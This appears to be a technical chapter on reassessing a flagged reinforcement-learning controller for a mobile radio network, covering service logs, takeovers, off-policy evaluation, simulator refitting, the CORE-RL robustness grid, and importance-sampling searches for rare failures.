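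Salako, Strigini and Zhao apply the same reasoning to an unchanged system that moves to new conditions. One of their cases is a stress test, where the trials contain more of the difficult situations than real use does. If the failure rate in each type of situation stays the same, the overall rate in use can't be higher than the rate in the trials. The radio operator's approval trials were easier than real use is now, because heavy load made up 5% of the trials and now makes up 30% of use. Trials with 40% heavy load would have been harder to pass, but their result would still apply today.

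A long record from the old conditions can count against the system. Salako and colleagues ask how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality in a second city to support a claim of at most one fatal event in 100 million miles. Clean miles in the first city initially reduce that number, sometimes to zero, but past a certain point more of them increase it without limit. This is because the stated beliefs allow a small chance that the car is superb in the first city and inadequate in the second. An enormous clean record in the first city is most likely explained by the car being superb there, but it provides no evidence against the car being inadequate in the second.

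The operator can avoid much of this by reusing the old record one condition at a time. If the replayed readings show that the policy hasn't changed, and ordinary load today resembles ordinary load at approval, then the 950 ordinary-load episodes still describe the present system. The rest of the calculation is simple. The operator splits its 5% error budget evenly between the two load levels. Ten failures in 950 episodes then give an upper bound of 1.93% for ordinary load, at 97.5% confidence. With heavy load at 30% of episodes, the overall rate stays within the limit only if the bound for heavy load is at most

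(5% − 0.7 × 1.93%) / 0.3 ≈ 12.2%

The fresh trials can now concentrate on heavy load. Twenty-nine heavy-load episodes without a failure would be enough, and that many occur in about a day. A controller that fails in 20% of heavy-load episodes has about a 1 in 650 chance of completing all 29 without a failure.

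## What service records can and cannot show

The operator may already have those heavy-load episodes. If it kept using the controller after the flag, a week of ordinary service will have produced about 210 of them, with their outcomes in the log. The log is direct evidence of the current policy's present reliability, and the operator can count failures as it would in a trial. To assess a retrained replacement or an earlier version, the operator needs off-policy evaluation, because the logged results come from a different policy. That takes far more data and rests on stronger assumptions.

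### When the same policy is still acting

Service records come from the real network under its real load, which no trial can fully reproduce. The operator should still set the start and end of the period before reading the outcomes, to avoid the kind of selection bias that affected the flagged window.

Episodes in service are also clustered in time. The 210 heavy-load episodes come from only seven days, and if any two from the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 210 are equivalent to about 54 independent episodes.

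Pooling the records also assumes that conditions have stopped changing. If they haven't, averaging a policy's own past results can mislead, as Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*. They imagine a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the rewards for both on later days. If each day of running lowers all later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs averages about 8.7 over its first 30 days and about 6.4 over the next 30, though its policy never changes. A radio controller that constantly adjusts its antennas could wear out the tilt motors in the same way. Before pooling a month of records, the operator should at least check whether the later weeks look worse than the earlier ones at the same load.

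Late verdicts cause a different error by making the recent failure rate look too low. Suppose the log records every episode as a success until an engineer confirms a failure, which takes five days. With a steady failure rate of 7%, the latest ten days would contain only 35 confirmed failures in 1,000 episodes, or 3.5%. Leaving out episodes too recent for a final verdict avoids this error.

Service records lack the outcomes of some episodes. If 200 episodes include eight known failures and ten lost outcomes, the failure rate in that sample was between 4% and 9%, before accounting for sampling error. Collecting more episodes doesn't narrow this range if the logger keeps losing 5% of outcomes. The lost episodes also may not resemble the rest, since an overloaded site is more likely than a quiet one to drop its records.

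### Takeovers

A takeover also hides an outcome, but the log may show a success in its place. Suppose that engineers or the fallback controller step in whenever an episode seems to be going wrong, and that they always rescue it. In this illustration, each ten-day period has 1,000 episodes:

| Period | Failures in the log | Takeovers | Takeovers that prevented a failure | Logged failure rate | Policy's own failure rate |
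|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 40 | 20 | 5% | 7% |
| Second | 50 | 80 | 50 | 5% | 10% |
| Third | 50 | 140 | 90 | 5% | 14% |

The policy's failure rate doubles while the logged rate stays at 5%. The operator can't see the fourth and last columns. Excluding episodes with takeovers hardly helps, because those are the ones in which the policy was struggling. The failure rate among the remaining episodes rises only from 5.2% to 5.8%.

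The operator can still put limits on the policy's own failure rate by counting every takeover as a success for the lower limit and as a failure for the upper one. The rate is then between 5% and 9% in the first period and between 5% and 19% in the third. The tripling of takeovers is itself a warning, although engineers who were quicker to intervene could also have caused it.

If the operator means to keep the engineers and the fallback in place, 5% is the right figure for some purposes, because it is the failure rate customers experience. But the approval then has to cover the whole arrangement, including enough staff to step in 14 times a day instead of four. Without them, the failure rate would be 14%.

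If failures are mild, the operator can learn more by skipping some takeovers at random. In the third period, it might leave the policy in charge after 28 of the 140 warnings. If 18 of those episodes fail, about 64% of the warnings are justified, which suggests that acting on all 140 would have prevented roughly 90 failures. With only 28 episodes, the margin of error is about 25 failures either way. The choice must be random because engineers who pick which warnings to ignore will pick the ones that look harmless.

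### Estimating a policy that was not acting

Suppose that the vendor now offers a retrained controller, and the operator wants to estimate its failure probability before letting it touch an antenna. The standard method is *importance sampling*. It keeps the recorded outcomes but gives more weight to episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. For n recorded episodes, the estimate is

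p̂ = (1/n) Σ fᵢwᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, n

where fᵢ is 1 if episode i failed and 0 if it succeeded. The weight wᵢ multiplies one ratio for each step of the episode:

wᵢ = Π new(aₜ | sₜ) / old(aₜ | sₜ), multiplied over t = 1, …, T

Here new(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a after reading s, and old(a | s) is the same probability for the policy in the log. Once the readings and actions are fixed, the chances of a sudden crowd or a lost signal are the same under both policies, so they cancel out and the assessor doesn't need a model of the network.

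Reweighting logged episodes to estimate a new policy's failure rate works well when each episode has one step. Suppose the old policy tilted an antenna down in 50 of 100 episodes, ten of which failed, and up in the other 50, two of which failed. The new policy would tilt down 80% of the time. Each "down" episode gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each "up" episode a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the new policy's estimated failure rate is (10 × 1.6 + 2 × 0.4)/100, or 16.8%.

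Importance sampling can give unusable estimates when episodes are long. It weights each logged episode by multiplying, over every step, the ratio of the action's probability under the policy being assessed to its probability under the policy that produced the log. If that ratio is 1.1 at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. One failed episode with that weight in a log of 1,000 would give an estimated failure probability of about 1,380%. *Weighted* importance sampling keeps the estimate between 0 and 100% by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. According to *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), this introduces some bias but reduces variance.

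How often extreme weights turn up depends on how far the two policies differ. Take an old policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps. As a rule of thumb, the number of recorded episodes that carry as much information as one real trial of the new policy is the average squared weight:

| New policy's probabilities at each step | Recorded episodes worth one trial |
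|---|---|
| 55% and 45% | 2.7 |
| 60% and 40% | 51 |
| 70% and 30% | 2.8 million |

At 100 episodes a day, the operator would need about 76 years of records to get the equivalent of one trial in the last row. With 20 separate antenna settings per step, even the mild 55–45 difference would require about 440 million recorded episodes per trial. Importance sampling could help the operator assess a slightly adjusted policy, but it would be of little use for a retrained one.

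*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) examines a refinement of importance sampling that weights each step's reward only by the ratios up to that step. It proves that the refinement's mean squared error can still grow as fast as 2 to the power of the number of steps, and that weighted importance sampling can need a number of episodes that grows equally fast. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that the refinement doesn't reliably reduce the variance for episodes of limited length. The refinement also doesn't help with a pass-or-fail verdict at the end of an episode, because that verdict is still weighted by the product of all the ratios.

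The error can be smaller if both policies choose among the same multi-step routines, because the ratios inside each routine cancel and only those for the choices between routines remain. With routines of at least ten steps, a 100-step episode has at most ten such choices. In a simulated taxi task, Guo and colleagues cut the error roughly tenfold with routines of up to three steps. But an outside assessor rarely knows whether two versions of a sealed controller share any routines.

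### A bound instead of an estimate

The operator's approval rule requires a confidence bound, and weights this uneven make a useful bound hard to compute. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) illustrates the problem with a simulated car that has to climb a hill in episodes of 20 steps, with returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In 100,000 recorded episodes, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality, a common way to bound an average, depends on that largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million even though the average can't be negative.

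Thomas and colleagues instead cap each weighted return at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. Lowering the cap discards more of the real return, but raising it allows a wider range of values, which loosens the bound. They use a twentieth of the records to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, so that the choice doesn't bias the result. In the car example, the best cap was about 100 and the 95% lower bound was 0.154.

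They also tried the method on an advertising problem, in a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one about 0.086. The method needed 2 million episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day would collect that many in a few days, but the radio operator would need 55 years. The bound also assumes that episodes are independent.

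An operator who borrows the method has to score successes as 1 and failures as 0, so that a lower bound on the success rate gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Scoring failures as 1 would make the method err on the unsafe side, because the cap would reduce how much failures with large weights count. The scoring also matters for actions that the old policy never took. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds when such actions are missing from the log, because the method in effect gives them a return of zero. If a success is worth 1, the method counts these actions as failures, which is an error on the safe side.

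Strict bounds are usually too pessimistic to be useful, according to *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), so in practice people use normal approximations. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) describes another approximation, which uses a bootstrap to measure how much the estimate varies. Earlier work found that resampling weighted returns in this way could reduce the data needed by a factor of ten. These approximate bounds can fall below the true failure probability more often than their stated error rate. The risk is greatest when a few rare episodes should carry most of the weight, because resampling can't produce an episode missing from the log.

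### Using a model to reduce the variance

A *model-based* estimate avoids the ratios. The assessor fits a model of the network to the log and runs the new policy in that model. The estimate varies much less from one log to another, but any error in the model biases it in a way that more episodes may never correct. The model is least accurate in states the old policy rarely reached, and the new policy may be in those states most of the time.

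A *doubly robust* estimate uses the model's prediction as a starting point and corrects it with the records. For a single decision, it is

model's prediction for the new policy + w × (recorded result − model's prediction for the recorded action)

When the model is good, the bracketed term is usually small, so a large weight does little harm. The correction also removes a bad model's bias on average, as long as the action probabilities are right. Thomas and Brunskill extended this approach in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and reported errors often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. But Guo and colleagues warn that in long episodes, such estimators either keep a high variance or rely entirely on the model.

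*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) bounds the new policy's expected return without multiplying ratios. Its method takes the functions that might give that return from each situation, keeps those that fit the records, and reports the highest and lowest values among them. The search requires assuming that the true function belongs to a restricted class, and an assessor may find that assumption hard to defend for an unfamiliar controller.

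### What a black box removes

All the weights so far require the probability of each recorded action, but the vendor's service returns only the action. If the policy is random, the engineers can estimate these probabilities by sending the same reading many times and counting how often each action is returned. For an action with a probability of 10%, it takes 1,000 queries to estimate that probability to within about a tenth of its value. A single 100-step episode would then take 100,000 queries, and errors of that size would multiply until the weight was typically off by a factor of about 2.6. The engineers would also have to estimate the new policy's probabilities this way. Nobody can estimate the old version's probabilities once the vendor has withdrawn it, so the operator should ask for them at the time of each decision.

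Continuous settings are even harder. The chance that a policy picks a tilt of exactly 4.2173 degrees is effectively zero, so the assessor has to estimate a joint probability density for all the antennas from the policy's repeated outputs.

Many deployed controllers are deterministic, so one action has a probability of 1 and every other action has a probability of 0. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that the weight becomes zero when the new policy proposes a different control. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) adds that existing methods can't evaluate actions that a deterministic policy never tried.

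Suppose an old and a new controller are both deterministic and agree on 99% of readings, with the disagreements scattered at random. They would agree throughout a 100-step episode only about 37% of the time, so about 366 of 1,000 episodes recorded with the old controller would be usable for assessing the new one. If ten of those 366 failed, the new controller's failure rate over the 1,000 episodes could be anywhere from 1%, if it succeeded in all the others, to about 64%, if it failed in all of them. Narrowing that range from the log requires a model.

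The operator could add some randomness itself. Its equipment sits between the service and the antennas, so it could occasionally shift a tilt by a small, safe amount and record the probability of doing so. Future records would then contain a few alternative tilts with known probabilities. But the antennas would no longer follow exactly the policy under assessment, and the weights would still multiply over the episode.

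Even when the probabilities are known, the log must also include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists this among the assumptions behind off-policy evaluation, as *sequential exchangeability*. Human takeovers easily violate it. If an engineer takes over after hearing about a motorway accident, the accident influences both the takeover and the load, but it isn't in the log. The records would then make the takeover look as if it caused the heavy load that followed.

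### Records from before the change

Even a perfect off-policy estimate applies only to the network as it was when the operator made the records. If a new tower block has since changed how signals travel, the approval log can only show how the retrained controller would have performed without it. Several methods extend old records to new conditions, but each works only if the change follows some pattern.

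Chandak and colleagues allow performance to change between episodes, provided that the way it changes stays fixed. Their method uses importance sampling to estimate how the new policy would have performed in each past episode, then learns how that performance changes between episodes and uses the pattern to forecast future performance. It also corrects for wear that the old policy caused, so that the estimate for a robot that walks doesn't include damage from an old policy that made it run. They assume that a policy's recent performance is enough to predict how it will change, that the old policy gave a reasonable probability to every action the new one might take, and that the log contains those probabilities. A network with slowly ageing equipment might satisfy the assumption of a fixed pattern, but an unannounced update or a new tower block wouldn't, because nothing earlier in the log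 resembles it. Chandak and colleagues concede that if changes are arbitrary, useful predictions of future performance may be impossible.

Calendar patterns are more practical to use. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, estimate how a policy will do next month by giving weight only to past records that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season. A regression model estimates the effects that this feature doesn't explain. The feature must occur in the log, and the old policy must have tried the actions that the new one would take. A narrow feature such as "Saturdays with a home match" reduces bias but leaves fewer records, and if the stadium opened last week, there are none. The method is designed for single decisions, such as which song to recommend, whereas the radio controller's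 actions change its later readings. The operator could still match dates, but the method's guarantee would not apply.

Old conditions sometimes return. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a quantity that jumps between a few recurring values. Its algorithms check for a change, test whether an old batch of data is compatible with the new conditions, and limit the harm from a wrong match. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the loss incurred while learning depends on the number of distinct values instead of the number of changes. This supports keeping last year's festival records for the next festival, but the result concerns efficient learning and doesn't provide an upper confidence bound on a failure probability.

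### A learning system under watch

A clinical trial of Oralytics in Los Angeles shows how a team can keep service records usable while a policy is learning. Oralytics is a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day, a reinforcement learning algorithm used data from a toothbrush with sensors to decide whether to send each participant a prompt. The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, each taking part for 70 days. The algorithm updated its policy every Sunday using all participants' data, so the team monitored a new policy each week.

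*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes three levels of alarm. Red means possible harm to participants or to the scientific value of the data, for instance from far too many prompts or a failure to save records. Yellow means the algorithm can't learn or personalise properly. Both trigger an immediate email to the engineers. Green covers problems the team must document so that later analyses can allow for them.

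The team had also prepared automatic responses. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists most of the faults in the table below. The monitoring paper reports the blank schedules.

| Fault | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The learning service went down for two days, on two occasions | 23, then 24 | The app followed the last schedule it had received |
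| The service failed to read its own database, on three occasions | 1, 1 and 5 | The service chose each prompt with a probability of 50% |
| Data on app use did not arrive, on eight days | 1 each day | The system stored the data point but did not learn from it |
| Another program stopped waiting for the schedules and sent out blank ones | Some of those enrolled | Engineers fixed it the next business day and recorded who had missed prompts, and when |

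In one case of missing app data, the engineers found that the growing number of participants had pushed the service over a limit on requests per minute. They arranged a more efficient way to request the data. As of spring 2024, the algorithm itself had caused no red alarms.

The blank schedules matter most to anyone who relies on logs. The learning service was working and had chosen its prompts, but some phones never received them. Judging from the service's log alone, the policy would have appeared to take actions that never happened. Clinical staff noticed the problem on a dashboard that showed how many participants had prompts scheduled. The radio operator can make the equivalent check by comparing the returned and applied settings it saved after the flag.

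Despite the monitoring, an engineering fault caused the system to store seven participants' data incorrectly. The later analysis covers only the other 72, so it leaves out nearly 9% of the participants.

The remaining records are unusually suitable for off-policy evaluation. The policy always kept its probabilities away from 0 and 1, so both options kept appearing in the records. The system logged each decision's probability and the code versions. The random fallback had a known probability of 50%, so an analyst can include those decisions too. The radio operator's existing records have none of this information, and the operator would have to ask the vendor to start logging it.

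The team also checked whether the algorithm had learned anything. One situation they examined was a morning when someone had brushed poorly for a week, had received several prompts and had not opened the app. The estimated benefit of a prompt in that situation rose over the weeks. Trella and colleagues reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulated trial in which prompts had no benefit in that situation. The simulated estimates looked much like the real ones, so the rise was probably due to chance. For an evening after poor brushing and few prompts, the real estimates moved well away from the simulated ones, which suggests that the algorithm had learned something about that situation.

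## Re-testing in simulation and searching for failures

A retrained controller has no service record, and the operator can learn little about it from the old controller's logs. In a simulator, the operator can run the new controller for thousands of episodes without moving a real antenna, but the results are useful only if the simulator matches the network as it is now. Suppose engineers tuned the simulator at the time of approval, when heavy load made up 5% of episodes. In that simulator, the present controller would still fail about 2% of the time, as it did in the approval trials, no matter how often it fails with this month's crowds.

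### Refitting the simulator

Drift can put two parts of the simulator out of date. One generates demand, or how many phones are where and when. The other computes the load and signal quality that result from a given antenna tilt and power. Engineers can update the first by replacing the old traffic figures with recent ones. To update the second, they give the simulator each recorded reading and the antenna settings that followed, have it predict the next reading, and adjust quantities such as the signal loss along each street until the predictions match the log. Records from the fallback controller are just as useful for this second update, because radio waves behave the same way whichever controller chose the settings.

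A simulator with enough adjustable quantities will match any log, so the engineers should hold back some records for checking. They should hold back whole days, since episodes from the same day resemble one another. Three checks are worth running on those days:

1. **One step ahead.** The simulator predicts each next reading from the recorded one.
2. **Whole episodes.** The simulator starts from a recorded episode's opening conditions and demand, the current controller chooses the settings, and the engineers compare the traffic, interference and outcome with the log. Small errors add up over 100 steps, so a simulator that does well one step ahead may still do badly here.
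3. **Another controller.** The engineers repeat the whole-episode check with the fallback. It chooses different settings, so a simulator that matches both controllers is more likely to be right about a third.

Counting failures is a weak check on the simulator. Suppose that 12 of the 60 heavy-load episodes in the held-back days failed, and that the simulator's failure rate under heavy load is 12%. At that rate, 12 or more failures in 60 episodes would happen about 5% of the time, so the engineers could barely reject the simulator. Yet if heavy load makes up 30% of episodes, a heavy-load failure rate of 12% gives an overall rate of about 4.3%, which is under the acceptance limit of 5%, while a rate of 20% gives 6.7%, which is over it. Comparing simulated interference and traffic with the recorded values gives the engineers much more data, because both vary in every episode, whether or not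 it fails.

If the engineers adjust the simulator after looking at the held-back days, they need new days for the next check. The network is running, so they only have to wait for more data. A harder problem is that the retrained controller may choose settings that neither of the other controllers ever used, and the simulator has no records of what happens under those settings. The engineers can at least count how often this happens and treat those episodes as untested.

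The engineers can also use a refitted simulator to help with diagnosis by adding the new tower block, keeping the same simulated crowds and measuring how many more episodes fail. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* makes the general point that simulated environments justify stronger causal assumptions than observation does.

The vendor's remote service complicates re-testing because the simulator has to query it at every step. Running 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each takes a million queries, or about 14 hours if the queries go one at a time and each takes a twentieth of a second. The engineers should record the service's version throughout the run, since an update partway through would mix two policies in one result.

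### CORE-RL's grid of disturbances

Refitting assumes that the engineers can tell how conditions have changed. If they can't, or if they expect more change, they can test the policy under a range of disturbances and see where it stops being acceptable. The CORE-RL pipeline of GS and colleagues, published in October 2026, does this. The assessor corrupts what the policy reads and what it does:

reading sent to the policy = true state + sensor noise

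action sent to the simulator = policy's action + action noise

Neither step requires access to the policy's internals. The assessor picks a few levels of each kind of noise and runs 10,000 fresh episodes at every combination. An episode fails if the policy misses the goal or exceeds the safety budget. For each combination, the assessor computes an upper confidence bound on the failure probability, raised so that the verdicts for all combinations hold together with 90% confidence. The combinations with a bound of at most 5% form the safe operating domain.

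GS and colleagues tried this on three simulated tasks. In SafetyAnt, a four-legged robot has to run within a speed limit. In SafetyPointGoal and SafetyCar, a point-shaped robot and a car, respectively, have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They trained policies with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with a "Lagrangian" version of each that penalises unsafe behaviour during training. Without any noise, only two of the twelve policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian.

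The joint failure criterion changed some conclusions. On SafetyAnt without noise, the PPO policy exceeded the safety budget in 97.5% of episodes and failed the task in 15.6%. With uniform sensor noise of 0.05, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 85% of episodes. An assessor who measured only safety would have concluded that sensor noise had fixed the policy. The car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed the task in 1.6% of episodes and exceeded the budget in 3.0%, so it would have passed on either criterion alone, but it narrowly missed the 5% limit on the joint criterion.

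The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyAnt had the best record without noise, and it was also extremely fragile. These are its failure rates under uniform noise:

| Action noise | No sensor noise | Sensor noise 0.05 | Sensor noise 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% (pass) | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| 0.05 | 3.4% (pass) | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| 0.10 | 16.2% | 91.6% | 92.5% |

Sensor noise of 0.05 raised the failure rate from 0.8% to about 91%. The grid has no points between 0 and 0.05, so the policy might tolerate noise of almost 0.05 or hardly any. Adding points in that gap would be more informative than running 10,000 episodes at each existing point, because a few hundred episodes are enough to reject a policy that fails nine times out of ten. GS and colleagues suggest adding episodes only where a pass still looks possible.

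### What the noise levels mean

The 91% looks even stranger because the same policy failed in only 3.1% of episodes when they applied what they call adversarial sensor noise of up to 0.06. Noise designed to cause harm should do at least as much damage as random noise of a similar size.

The likely explanation is that the two numbers use different units. GS and colleagues scale the random noise to the range of each reading, but they don't state how they scale the adversarial noise. If a load reading can range from 0 to 1,000 phones, noise of 0.05 scaled to that range could shift the reading by 50 phones, while an unscaled shift of 0.06 would be a small fraction of one phone. An assessor can't tell which kind of noise is worse until they convert both amounts into the reading's own units, such as phones, degrees or decibels.

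Scaling the noise to the full range can also exaggerate a policy's weakness. If a cell's load normally stays between 100 and 200 phones, a shift of 50 is half its usual range, and few working counters are that inaccurate. The operator would do better to base the noise on measured sensor errors. It should also simulate specific faults, such as a counter that reports half the true load, because noise that varies around the right value doesn't reproduce them.

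The safety budget matters as much as the noise. For the same policy under adversarial noise, the upper bound averaged over the grid was 3.2% with the budget of 100 that GS and colleagues used for their main results. It was 38% with a budget of 50 and 80% with a budget of 25, which was the cost limit during training. An operator that hasn't derived its budget from a real requirement can therefore reach almost any verdict by changing the budget.

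### Using CORE-RL after a flag

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for deciding whether to accept a policy before deployment, so using it after a flag is an extension. The main change is that the centre of the grid has to be the refitted simulator. Their results for the car show how much this matters. They changed its physics and surroundings as well as adding noise. These are the TRPO-Lagrangian policy's failure rates without sensor noise:

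| Change | Failure rate | Settings that passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 0 of 1 |
| Mass, friction or both up or down by a quarter | 4.6% to 5.3% | 0 of 8 |
| Physics drawn at random for each episode | 4.3% to 5.3% | 1 of 3 |
| Actions delayed by one to five steps | 4.0% to 4.6% | 7 of 9 |
| Layout changed mildly | 17.4% to 18.9% | 0 of 3 |
| Layout changed severely | 14.6% to 15.8% | 0 of 3 |

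Changing the layout roughly quadrupled the failure rate in the mild case, while action noise in the old layout barely changed it. A new stadium beside a mast is much more like a new layout than like noise, so an operator that only added noise to its old simulator could miss the change that matters most. The labels also don't reliably indicate difficulty, since the "mild" layouts were harder than the severe ones.

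For the smaller changes, all the failure rates are so close to 5% that the verdicts partly reflect chance. GS and colleagues conclude that this policy is unreliable under delay but tolerates randomised physics. Their failure rates suggest the opposite, because the policy passed seven of the nine settings with a delay and only one of the three with randomised physics. An assessor should read the individual bounds before accepting a summary of the map, and should treat a single pass surrounded by near misses as undecided.

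GS and colleagues trained each policy with a single random seed. This isn't a problem for an operator assessing one particular controller, since it doesn't need to know how policies trained with other seeds would perform. But the results can't show that TRPO-Lagrangian training generally produces more reliable policies. They also acknowledge that they haven't yet tested the pipeline in a real deployment, so nobody knows how well its map would match one.

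CORE-RL's bound on reward can be useless. On SafetyPointGoal, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy had an average return of about 22, and the lower bound on that average was about −278. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

lower bound = average − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible returns, N is the number of episodes, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 10,000 episodes and a total permitted error of 10% split nine ways, the square root is about 0.015. The gap of 300 therefore implies an assumed range of about 20,000, in a task where the policy averages 22. Narrowing the gap to 1 would take 900 million episodes. On SafetyAnt, where the average return was about 2,863, the same gap of 300 left a useful bound. An assessor can tighten the bound by proving a narrower range of possible returns, or by using a method that accounts for how much the returns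 vary. Even a tight bound would apply only to the average return. GS and colleagues at one point describe the bound as the minimum reward that the policy would receive, but single episodes can fall far below it.

### Searching for rare failures

Plain simulation is enough to check the operator's 5% limit. If a controller fails in 7% of simulated episodes, running 10,000 episodes estimates that rate to within about half a percentage point. But the operator may also want to know how often the controller could cut off emergency calls across the whole cluster, which should almost never happen. Estimating a probability of one in 10,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly a million episodes of plain simulation, or 100 million queries to the vendor's service.

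Assessors therefore search for failures instead of waiting for them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks. Let x be everything the surroundings do during an episode, such as each arrival of a crowd and each lost reading, and let p(x) be its probability in real operation.

- **Falsification** looks for any x that makes the system fail.
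- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the x with the highest p(x) among those that make it fail.
- **Failure-probability estimation** computes the chance of a failure when x occurs with its real frequency.

For the radio controller, falsification might find a failure in which 40,000 phones connect in the same second while three masts lose power, but this may never happen. The most likely failure could be a moderate crowd combined with one late reading, and the vendor should probably fix that first. To guide a search, the assessor can score each episode by how close it came to failing, for example by how much of the safety budget was left. The search then concentrates on conditions in which the controller came close to failing.

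The number of failures a search finds depends on how heavily it targets them, so the count alone doesn't give a failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate the rate from the search results with the same weighted average used in off-policy evaluation, except that the assessor keeps the policy fixed and changes how often difficult conditions occur. If a condition x has probability p(x) in deployment and q(x) in the search, each failure under x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x).

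In an invented example, a sudden surge in demand occurs in 0.1% of real episodes, and the assessor makes it occur in half of 1,000 simulated ones. Of the 500 surge episodes, 100 end in the loss of emergency calls. None of the 500 others do. Each surge episode has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

(100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0002

or 0.02%, although 10% of the simulated episodes failed. In 1,000 ordinary simulated episodes, the assessor would probably have seen no such failure at all.

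A single failure in an episode without a surge would have raised the estimate from 0.02% to 0.22%, because each of these episodes has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. With no failures in 500 such episodes, the failure probability without a surge could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which is 30 times the estimate. An assessor who needs an upper bound therefore has to devote much of the testing to ordinary conditions, where failures seem least likely.

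This use of importance sampling suits a black-box policy much better than off-policy evaluation does. Off-policy weights depend on the policy's action probabilities, which the vendor hides. Here the same policy acts in both cases, so its action probabilities cancel out and the weights depend only on probabilities from the assessor's own simulator.

### Two search methods and their results

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) choose each new test using the results so far. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts whether given conditions cause a failure and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three tests: one where the model is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. All three favour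 conditions that are likely in operation, though this preference fades over time for the first two. At the end, the assessor estimates the probability of failure by weighting the model's predictions by how often each condition occurs.

The method was applied to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The tests varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, or 57%. Its estimated failure probability in operation was only 0.58%, so plain sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. The probability estimate settled after a little more than 400 tests.

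All three kinds of test mattered. With 90 tests on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, the full method's estimate of the failure probability was off by about 4% of the true value. With boundary tests alone, the error was 94%, because the search can stay in one region and miss the other.

Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate depends heavily on the assumed frequencies of different conditions. If drift has changed only the mix of conditions, the earlier tests still show where the system fails, and the assessor can recompute the estimate with new frequencies without running new tests. If the policy or the network's response has changed, those results no longer apply. The runway study also varied only two conditions, whereas a radio episode can go wrong at any of its 100 steps.

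*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) handles long episodes by choosing a disturbance at each step according to the current state. A small neural network makes the choice, at first imitating the real frequencies of disturbances. The algorithm then simulates a batch of episodes, tends to keep those that are both close to failure and reasonably likely, trains the network on them and repeats. In a test with a balancing pendulum, the network learned to push the pendulum further in the direction it was already leaning. The weight of an episode is again a product of one ratio per step, here the real probability of the disturbance divided by its probability in the search. The estimate is unbiased only if the search gives some chance to every disturbance that could really occur and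 lead to failure.

They compared the method with plain simulation and with the cross-entropy method, which here learned disturbances that don't depend on the state. Each estimate used 50,000 simulated episodes, and the errors are averages over ten attempts, as a share of the true probability:

| System | Steps | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Plain simulation | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
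| Balancing pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The "true" values are estimates from ten million plain simulations. For the pendulum, those simulations produced only about 200 failures, so the estimate is uncertain by about 7%. The new method's 6% error is within that uncertainty, so this comparison can't show whether the method is more accurate than that.

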